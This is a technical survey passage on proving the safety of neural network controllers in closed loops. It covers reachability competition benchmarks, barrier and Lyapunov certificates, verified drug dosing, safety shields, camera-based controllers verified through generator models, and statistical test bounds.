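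A refutation does not always mean the network is at fault. In VerticalCAS, networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. In the cases checked, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The pilot always responds to the advice either in the middle of the permitted range or in the worst way. With both kinds of response, the tools proved the specification for the slowest descent and refuted it for the two fastest. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved it for the middle response and refuted it for the worst.

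For the two fastest descents, the benchmark's own equations show that no controller could have succeeded from every starting height. The pilot can accelerate at no more than a third of gravity. Even if the pilot pulled up that hard from the start, an aircraft that began 129 feet above the other and descended at 25.5 feet per second would be 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, inside the forbidden 100 feet. At 28.5 feet per second, it would be about 93 feet above.

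The VerticalCAS proofs cover only two fixed rules for the pilot's response, although the specification covers every possible sequence of responses. A pilot who varies the response might receive different advice and follow a different path. The period they cover also ends 15 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation and could collide.

### The hardest benchmarks

The tools differed most clearly on the quadrotor. CORA proved the specification about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, and JuliaReach proved it only for a range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. JuliaReach's developers saw no reason in simulations to doubt the controller, so the limit was the precision of the computed sets.

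No tool proved or refuted the docking specification, which requires a spacecraft approaching another to keep its speed at or below 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this formula, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The fastest starting speed is also very close to the limit. At the closest starting point, d is 99 and the limit is 0.403, while the fastest starting speed is 0.396. An over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed would therefore prevent a proof. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the fastest starting speed fell to 0.198 and the proof took 7 seconds.

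The cart-pole problem is hard partly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which means the tools have to carry their errors through 500 control steps, ten times as many as in any other benchmark. The specification is also strict, requiring the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which had the same 12 benchmarks and one more tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved almost the same problems in both years. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum went from 40 minutes to 14, and its longest TORA proof went from 232 seconds to 66.

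### New methods in 2026

Researchers have published several faster or more precise methods outside the competition. CLIPPER, a verifier presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), extends the branch-and-bound method for single networks to the closed loop. It links the network and plant calculations for all the time steps into one graph, so it can bound a late state directly in terms of the starting state. This preserves relations that a step-by-step calculation would lose. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the set of states at an intermediate step as well as at the start. In tests on two benchmarks, with the number of pieces held fixed, splitting at both points made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

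Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 checks from the 2025 competition. They first converted the plants to discrete time by treating each variable's rate of change as constant during a control step. This simplification alters the problems enough that the specifications for the single pendulum and two of the TORA controllers fail in the discrete versions, although competition tools proved them in continuous time.

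Eight of the 12 specifications still hold. Of those eight, CLIPPER proved six, CORA proved five and immrax proved three. CLIPPER verified cruise control in 0.5 seconds, while CORA took 60 seconds, but CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. No tool proved the discrete version of the quadrotor or docking specification.

The tests also suggest that the network is not the main source of error in these benchmarks. CLIPPER can split either the states or the network's individual units, whichever should tighten the bounds more, and it never split a unit in these tests. In the unicycle's network of 500 units, only 7 could switch between active and inactive in the first pass, and most of the error came from approximating the plant.

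A second test involves a larger network and a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped obstacle. As in the taxiing benchmark, an image generator replaces the camera. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and for 3,868 of them it had found neither a proof of safety nor a crash in simulation. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undecided. Some of these proofs required no analysis of the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time.

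Xie and Alanwar approximated the plant and the controller with Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point and can be very inaccurate further away, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error across the whole range. The change let the analysis of one TORA controller handle a starting range 102 times the published width, up from 76 times. For another controller, the limit rose from 108 to 181 times. The gain for a cruise-control network was only 5%. Chebyshev polynomials gave no practical benefit at the published starting ranges, where the two methods' results agreed to eight digits.

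Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute forward from the starting states and backward from the goal to find earlier states that are certain to reach it. If the forward set fits inside the backward set when the two meet, every run reaches the goal. On the largest of three networks for the unicycle problem, which models a car, 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps took 6 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for forward analysis alone. Proving that the car also avoids unsafe states requires a further computation. With that included, the method was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis alone across the three networks. On the easier TORA problem, the backward steps took more time than they saved. All these networks were new, modelled on the competition's.

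*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends reachability analysis to recurrent networks, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. For recurrent networks with ReLU units, the method can compute the reachable set exactly. Exact computation is computationally demanding, so the user can limit how many units the method treats exactly, and it approximates the rest. The method assumes that a second recurrent network represents the plant, so a proof about a physical plant would also depend on how closely that network matches it.

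None of these methods has solved the competition's version of the docking or cart-pole benchmark. CLIPPER returned no answer on docking and was not tested on the cart-pole. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the docking benchmark's equations, but with a new controller that adds a neural correction to a standard linear formula. Its results do not apply to the competition's network, which has 512 hidden units and was trained to dock by reinforcement learning.

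## What has been proved for unlimited time?

Reachability tools follow the closed loop step by step, so their proofs cover only a fixed time horizon. But a cruise-control system has to stay safe however long the trip is. Proofs without a time limit rely on a set of states that the loop can never leave.

### Invariants and barrier functions

Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the state that follows x when the controller π runs the plant f. A set S is an invariant if

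for every x in S, g(x) is also in S.

The condition concerns one step, but induction extends it to every later step. If x₀ is in S then so is x₁, if x₁ is in S then so is x₂, and so on. Finding an invariant that contains every starting state and no unsafe state therefore proves safety for unlimited time. Over-approximation errors cannot build up, because the verifier analyzes only one step.

The set of safe states is usually not an invariant. For example, a car that has not yet hit a wall is in a safe state, even if it is already going too fast to stop. If the car's maximum deceleration is b, an invariant has to leave out every state in which the distance to the wall is less than v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. Finding such an invariant is the hard part of the proof.

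Researchers usually describe the set with a function. A barrier function B gives each state a number, and the invariant consists of the states where that number is zero or less. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(g(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

A plant that moves continuously has no "next" state, so the last condition instead limits how fast B can rise. Li and colleagues require, with the signs changed to match the list above, that dB/dt ≤ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, for some positive constant α. B may rise towards zero, but the limit on its speed shrinks as it gets closer, so it never crosses zero.

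### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that nothing bad happens, which is also true of a car that never leaves the garage. A Lyapunov function shows in addition that the loop settles at a target state x*. For a loop that moves in steps, a function V on an invariant S has to satisfy:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with κ a fixed number between 0 and 1.

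V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, so after t steps it is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value. S therefore lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the target.

Take a plant with one state variable:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step and is six times as large after ten steps. The formula u = −0.7x would halve it at every step instead. Suppose that a network has learned to imitate this formula, and that a verifier for single networks has proved, for every x from −1 to 1, that

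|π(x) + 0.7x| ≤ 0.1|x|.

The next state is then 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1|x|, so its size is at most 0.6|x|. With V(x) = x², V(g(x)) ≤ 0.36V(x), which meets the last condition with κ = 0.64. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant because every step shrinks the state. After ten steps, at most about 0.6% of the original deviation remains. This closed-loop guarantee holds for all time, and it follows from an open-loop property of the network and a line of algebra about the plant.

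The assumed bound forces π(0) to be exactly zero, but a trained network might output 0.01 there. If the error could be as large as 0.1|x| + 0.01, the next state could be as large as 0.6|x| + 0.01, and the proof would show only that the state settles to within 0.025 of zero. Real proofs often have this weaker form. For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and show that every run enters it in finite time and stays there.

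Bounded disturbances have a similar effect. If a gust can add anything from −0.2 to 0.2 to the state at each step, the magnitude of the next state is at most 0.6|x| + 0.2, and the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant. In general, if the controller reduces V by a fraction κ at each step and a disturbance then adds at most v, the states with V at most ρ form an invariant when v ≤ κρ. This is because, at V = ρ, the disturbance adds no more to V than the controller removes.

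### Checking a certificate with a network verifier

Barrier and Lyapunov functions are certificates that prove safety or stability once their conditions are shown to hold. A network verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check those conditions, but it accepts only boxes of inputs, and an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, is seldom a box. With two or more state variables, a run that starts in a corner of a box may leave the box before it settles. Requiring the Lyapunov function V to decrease everywhere in the box is also too strict, and Li and colleagues warn that this check is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

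Their solution is to choose a level ρ and let S contain the states in the box where V is below ρ. The verifier then has to prove that every x in the box satisfies one of two alternatives:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- g(x) is in the box and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

A state in S fails the first condition, so it must satisfy the second. Its successor is therefore in the box with V still below ρ, so it is also in S. Since V, π and f can all be parts of one large formula, the verifier can treat them as a single network.

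### Training the controller and certificate together

For the one-variable plant, x² works as a certificate. For most systems nobody knows a suitable function in advance, so researchers train a second network to serve as one, often at the same time as the controller. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

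1. Train the networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. Ask a verifier whether the conditions hold at every state.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and train again.

The loop ends when the verifier succeeds or, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes, when it reaches a limit such as a timeout. Unreliable training does not undermine the proof, because the verifier checks the finished certificate from scratch. The software tool FOSSIL automates the procedure for both kinds of certificate.

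Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied a version of it to nine control tasks with two to six state variables, including a unicycle, a robot arm and a robot dog. Their certificate is a network whose value is zero or less on the proposed invariant, like a barrier function. They found that a newly trained certificate usually has many counterexamples, but a verifier returns only one at a time. So they added a stage between training and verification that searches for counterexamples in batches, without proving anything, and started the verifier only when that search found almost none.

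Retraining can shrink the proposed invariant, because the conditions apply only to states inside it and the easiest way to remove a counterexample is to exclude it. In some experiments by Yang and colleagues, the invariant became empty, which satisfies the conditions but guarantees nothing. To counteract this, they looked for safe states outside the invariant from which the system enters it in one step, and trained the network to include them. Adding such a state to a valid invariant always gives another valid invariant.

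Verification time was the other obstacle. One fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables took more than two hours to verify. To reduce the number of cases to check, Yang and colleagues trained their networks so that neighbouring states activate the same units where possible.

Yang and colleagues obtained verified certificates for all nine tasks. Most earlier methods had handled fewer than four state variables. Two earlier projects had reached six, for a humanoid and a quadrotor, but the training took hours and the certified regions were small. Yang and colleagues say their procedure can also fail, for instance when the search keeps finding counterexamples or verification exceeds its time limit, and that these problems persist as the number of state variables grows.

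Li and colleagues favour a different remedy, certified training, which penalises the verifier's worst-case bound over whole boxes of states rather than only violations at sampled states. It splits a box when the bound is too loose. Training then pushes directly towards a network that the verifier can handle. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

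### The competition's certificate benchmarks

Both lines of work supply benchmarks for the annual competition for single-network verifiers. The cersyve benchmark comes from the nine tasks of Yang and colleagues. Each of its networks combines the certificate, controller, plant and safety constraint, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to prove two inequalities throughout a bounded state space, which together mean that no state in the proposed invariant breaks the constraint or has a successor outside it. Kaulen and colleagues contrast this with most of the competition's other benchmarks, which cover only small neighbourhoods of particular inputs or part of the state space. The 2026 competition used 12 of these networks, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half each.

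LSNC-ReLU, the other benchmark, concerns the stability of the planar quadrotor. It has six inputs and only 275 parameters. The quadrotor's real equations contain sines and cosines, which many verifiers can't handle, so the benchmark uses a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the equations, as the plant. A proof therefore shows only that the controller stabilises the approximation. Extending the result to the original equations would require bounding the approximation error and including it in the proof, for example as a disturbance.

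The 2026 competition included 80 LSNC-ReLU checks and allowed less than half a minute for each on average. Each check covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. One successful check shows that the Lyapunov conditions hold within that ring, but a region of attraction requires them to hold all the way in towards the target.

### VerSAILLE: reusing a proof about safe actions

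For some systems, control engineers have already worked out by hand which actions are safe, so nobody needs to train a certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such results to neural networks.

It starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. The running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration only if the car can still avoid a crash by braking fully at the next decision.

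For example, suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If it decides every 0.1 seconds, the gap will shrink by 1 metre before the next decision, so the envelope allows it to hold its speed only when the gap is more than 11 metres.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, an engineer can prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time, including the moments between decisions. The proof also supplies an invariant. VerSAILLE uses both to produce a specification for the network:

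for every state in the invariant, the network's action is one that the envelope allows.

This is an open-loop property. Teuber and colleagues proved that any network that satisfies it inherits the envelope's guarantee.

The specification is harder to check than most open-loop properties. Stopping distances depend on the square of the speed, and the rules combine many cases with "and" and "or", but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a program that splits the problem into linear questions. When a linear question yields a counterexample, the program checks whether it violates the exact formula or only the approximation. In their aircraft study, simply expanding the specification could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, but their method needed about 19,000.

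### Collision avoidance without a time limit

The aircraft study covers the same task as the VerticalCAS benchmark. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units, or 270 ReLUs in all. The control envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on the safety of such systems. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and every vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft up to 100 feet per second. The verification result depends on the advice already in force.

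| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
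| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network changes the advice to a descent. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues describe the near collision as avoidable, so the network is at fault, unlike in the VerticalCAS cases where no advice could have kept the aircraft far enough apart.

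The two proofs cover unlimited time but are limited in other ways. They exclude "clear of conflict", the advisory that tells the pilot no action is needed. They also apply only to intruders in level flight, and a partial search found counterexamples for the same two networks when the intruder climbs or descends. The cruise-control guarantee also has no time limit but assumes that the car in front never brakes, whereas the competition's proof covers a lead car that brakes, but only for five seconds.

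Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but they discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

The largest networks verified in the paper are the collision-avoidance networks, which have 270 units. Earlier comparable work over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30. According to the paper, the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are actually safe over unlimited time, not the verifier.

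### Vancomycert: a drug-dosing controller

VerSAILLE depends on an existing safety proof, whereas *Vancomycert* builds one from scratch for a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The theorem states that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the network gives.

The patient is a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

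C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume, kₐ the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as mD, where m depends only on the three constants. The effects of several doses add up.

The proof needs one property of the network. If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose π(c), then

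c + m·π(c) ≤ C_safe.

For example, if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, the network may give a dose that adds at most 8 at its peak. The interval between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose is wearing off when the next one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most the current concentration, c, and the new dose adds at most its peak, m·π(c). The total stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies again.

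The property is linear in the dose, which suits a network verifier. The network takes five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs. The verifier Marabou checks the property for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with stated ranges for the other inputs. The rest of the argument is a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's result without rechecking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the conclusion.

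The Rocq proof holds for any absorption rate, elimination rate and volume, but Marabou can check the network only for specific values, so each new set of constants requires a new check. The model also keeps these constants fixed throughout treatment. A patient whose kidneys begin to fail would eliminate the drug more slowly than the model assumes, and that is when an overdose is most likely. The model describes a dose taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

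The theorem itself has a smaller gap. The patient may start with some of the drug already in the blood, but the theorem uses that amount only to choose the first dose and never adds it to the running total. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none, but for others the theorem covers only the drug that the network gives. The gap looks repairable, since the initial amount only declines and the same induction should work if every measurement includes it.

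The specification contains no lower limit either, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. The network learned from simulated patients dosed every 12 hours by a simple rule. *Vancomycert* aimed to show that the chain of proofs can be completed, and it does not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

### Random disturbances

An invariant can hold despite gusts of wind as long as the gusts have a maximum strength. A disturbance that follows a bell curve has no maximum. If such a disturbance enters the loop undiminished at every step, a large enough gust will eventually push the system out of any bounded set, however good the controller is. A guarantee for unlimited time then has to be probabilistic and cover something achievable, such as reaching a goal before anything goes wrong.

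The usual certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. It replaces a Lyapunov function, which must decrease on every run and not just on average.

For example, suppose a random disturbance adds ξx to the state of the one-variable plant at each step, where ξ has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The disturbance then shrinks as the state approaches zero. The state will grow on some steps, but the expected value of x² after a step is at most (0.36 + 0.25)x² = 0.61x², so V(x) = x² is a supermartingale wherever the bound on the network holds.

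Suppose a run starts at x = 0.1, where V is 0.01, and fails if the state ever reaches 1 or −1, where V is 1. Let p be the probability of failure. If we stop each run when it fails, the average final value of V is at least p, because every failed run contributes at least 1 and V is never negative. This average cannot exceed the starting value of 0.01, so p is at most 1%. The state therefore has at least a 99% probability of staying between −1 and 1 forever.

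Proving that the loop also reaches a goal requires V to fall by at least some fixed amount on average at every step until the loop gets there. This rules out runs that wander for ever. The probability of success depends on how many times higher V is at the unsafe states than at the start. A guarantee of 95%, the level that Kong and colleagues chose for their pendulum, requires V to be at least 20 times as high. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina extended this kind of certificate to plants that move continuously.

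Checking a supermartingale is harder than checking a Lyapunov function because the verifier must bound an average over all possible disturbances at every state. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of the disturbances. In the example, the expected value of V after a step is at most (0.36 + σ²)V, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ. If σ were 0.85 instead of 0.5, this bound would exceed V, and the 99% guarantee would no longer follow.

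## What can be proved when the policy is too large to analyse?

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified for unlimited time have 270 units. A policy that steers by camera or follows instructions in English can have millions or billions of parameters, far more than closed-loop verifiers can handle. Instead of verifying these policies directly, researchers prove that a filter around the policy is safe, replace the camera with a simpler model, bound the probability of failure on a random run, or study much smaller networks of the same type.

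### Filters that override unsafe actions

A shield, or safety filter, sits between the policy and the plant. It passes on the actions it has verified as safe and replaces the others. The theorem is about the filter and a model of the plant, so the policy can be any size and can change during training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, a policy opens or closes the inflow valve. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or fill up, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Within those rules, the policy learns by trial and error to save energy.

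After the valve opens, the tank can gain 6 litres before the policy may close it. The shield therefore stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since a tank at 94 could reach 100. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the policy may reopen it, so when the water runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

An algorithm derives these limits by treating the problem as a game. The environment may do anything that the model of the tank allows, and the shield wins if the rules hold forever. The algorithm finds every winning state, meaning a state from which the shield can win whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. The shield then allows an action only if every state that could follow is winning. Each winning state has at least one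 such action, so the tank never leaves the winning states, by the same induction as for an invariant.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk that no later action could remove.

Both proofs depend on the model. The game counts any observation the model rules out as a win for the shield, so the theorem would no longer apply if water entered at 3 litres per second.

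The shield also needs the state of the controlled system as input. In another experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a deep network that played the Atari game Seaquest from the screen image alone. The shield enforced two rules, one of which was that the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded player never broke either rule and scored as well as an unshielded one, and nobody had to analyse the network. But the shield took the depth and oxygen level directly from the game's simulator. A shield on a real vehicle would have to rely on sensors, and perhaps on another learned network to interpret their readings.

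### What a filter costs

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues measured the effect of filters on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. They linearised its equations around a hover, added bounded disturbances and computed an invariant set of safe states. Their filter accepts an action if every state the drone could reach next lies in that set. Otherwise, depending on the design, it substitutes a random safe action, the nearest safe action or the action of a backup controller. Another design lets the policy choose only from safe actions. Combining these designs with different ways of learning from a corrected action gave 11 filtered versions of each training algorithm.

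The table shows results for three algorithms over 30 flights after training. A reward closer to zero is better, and a violation score of 0 means the drone never left the safe set.

| Training algorithm | Violation score, no filter | Reward, no filter | Reward with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.44 to −0.27 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 0 | −0.11 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

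Every filtered version had a violation score of 0. For the first two algorithms, the filter also increased the reward. The third had learned to fly safely without a filter, and ten of its eleven filtered versions received less reward than the unfiltered version.

A filter can end up overriding the policy in most steps, as it did in 86% of steps for one version of continuous PPO. When Krasowski and colleagues kept the same kind of filter but penalised the policy during training for each intervention, the share of overridden steps fell to 10% and the reward rose from −0.43 to −0.28.

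In theory, a safety filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the largest invariant set that contains no failures. A filtered policy can still take every safe action, so the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe one. The paper also proves that training algorithms with a convergence guarantee keep that guarantee when the filter is in place. In the paper's experiments, filtered policies had no safety violations during training and matched or outperformed unfiltered ones.

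The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, and building one is difficult. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one standard way to compute the largest safe set becomes infeasible beyond four state variables. A smaller safe set is easier to find, but a filter that uses it also blocks some safe actions, and an overcautious filter might keep a car stopped at the side of the road indefinitely.

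Other filters allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. In a simulated grid where the player can slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still allow a few violations.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, train a network to estimate the future cost of each action instead of using a model of the plant. Their theorem limits the average cost, not the cost of each run. The limit depends on how accurate the network is, so the guarantee again depends on a learned component.

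### Replacing the camera with a generator

Camera-based controllers are hard to verify even when they are small. An 8-by-16 greyscale image gives the controller 128 inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way round this for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The aircraft's network looks at the image and estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A simple formula then sets the steering angle:

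φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator network, as in the taxiing benchmark. This left only four inputs: p, θ and two that account for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centreline is in view.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that it never leaves the runway, except for some starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the analysis was inconclusive.

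The proofs hold only for images from the generator, which learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. To keep the analysis manageable, they simplified the original images, which were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and replaced the first generator with a smaller network that imitates it (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*). After their first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator produced faulty images at the edges of its input range, so they cut the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, which left 64% of the original combinations.

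The generator was checked by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator covers the training images, but it can't show that the training images cover everything a camera will see.

### A complete proof with a poor picture

The same approach has now settled all 10,000 cells of the emergency-braking benchmark, of which CLIPPER left 2,752 undecided. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. More than half of the proofs needed backward analysis, which traces back from a crash to the earlier states that could lead to it.

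Most of the crashes would happen with any controller, because the car can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared. From almost a third of the starting distances and speeds, even full braking from the first moment could not prevent a collision.

The benchmark's generator is a more serious problem. Its images have about the right average brightness but lose the structure of the scene. They score only 0.45 against frames from the driving simulator on a standard similarity measure, where identical images score 1. The proof is complete, but it applies to a car whose camera produces these generated images, which look quite different from the road.

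For the colour version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues trained a better generator. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a stated range of conditions. It scores 0.82 and has 29,000 parameters, compared with 0.49 and 3.9 million for the earlier colour generator. They have used it to settle over 80% of the cells so far.

To get this result, the researchers had to simplify the controller. They replaced its distance-estimating network, which uses attention (the operation at the core of transformers), with a conventional image network of 98,000 parameters. In a comparison with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the conventional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, 1.7 million parameters. However, the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

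Akinwande and colleagues point out that they measured the similarity between generator and camera but did not prove it, and that all their images come from a simulator.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves images out of the proof. It assumes that the error in the estimated state never exceeds a fixed bound, and computes whether the worst possible sequence of errors could cause a failure before the time limit. For the taxiing aircraft, a constant error of 1 metre in p would make it settle 1 metre from the centreline, and errors that vary over time could be worse. The vision network can then be any size, but someone has to show that its errors stay within the bound, and for a large network that evidence will usually come from tests.

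### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that all n do succeed. We can then rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The borderline value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3 million, that it is below one in a million. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The size of the policy makes no difference.

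However, showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. A bound of one in a billion requires 3 billion runs without a failure. At 1,000 simulated runs per second, that would take 35 days, and the bound would hold only for the simulator.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the runs came from. A policy that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.7% chance of passing 3 million random tests, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Against such an attacker, a proof that covers every input in a set is much more valuable than a statistical bound.

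Conformal prediction uses test runs to bound a quantity instead of a failure rate. Suppose a model predicts a robot's path, and engineers record the largest gap between the predicted and actual path in each of 99 runs. They take the 95th smallest gap as their bound. If the next run comes from the same source, its gap is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 gaps, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. The 95% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and an unlucky set of 99 runs can give a bound that fails more than 5% of the time.

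The verification tool NNV includes a conformal mode that scales better to large networks and inputs than its exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees, according to its developers' description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues.

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness radius for a classifier of any size. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies gets the winning label, with p above one half, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

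R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and 1,000 fresh noisy copies of an image all get the label "stop sign". By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which makes R about 0.69. On this scale, turning one grey pixel from black to white is a change of 1. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it concerns a single decision, so it is an open-loop property.

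### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

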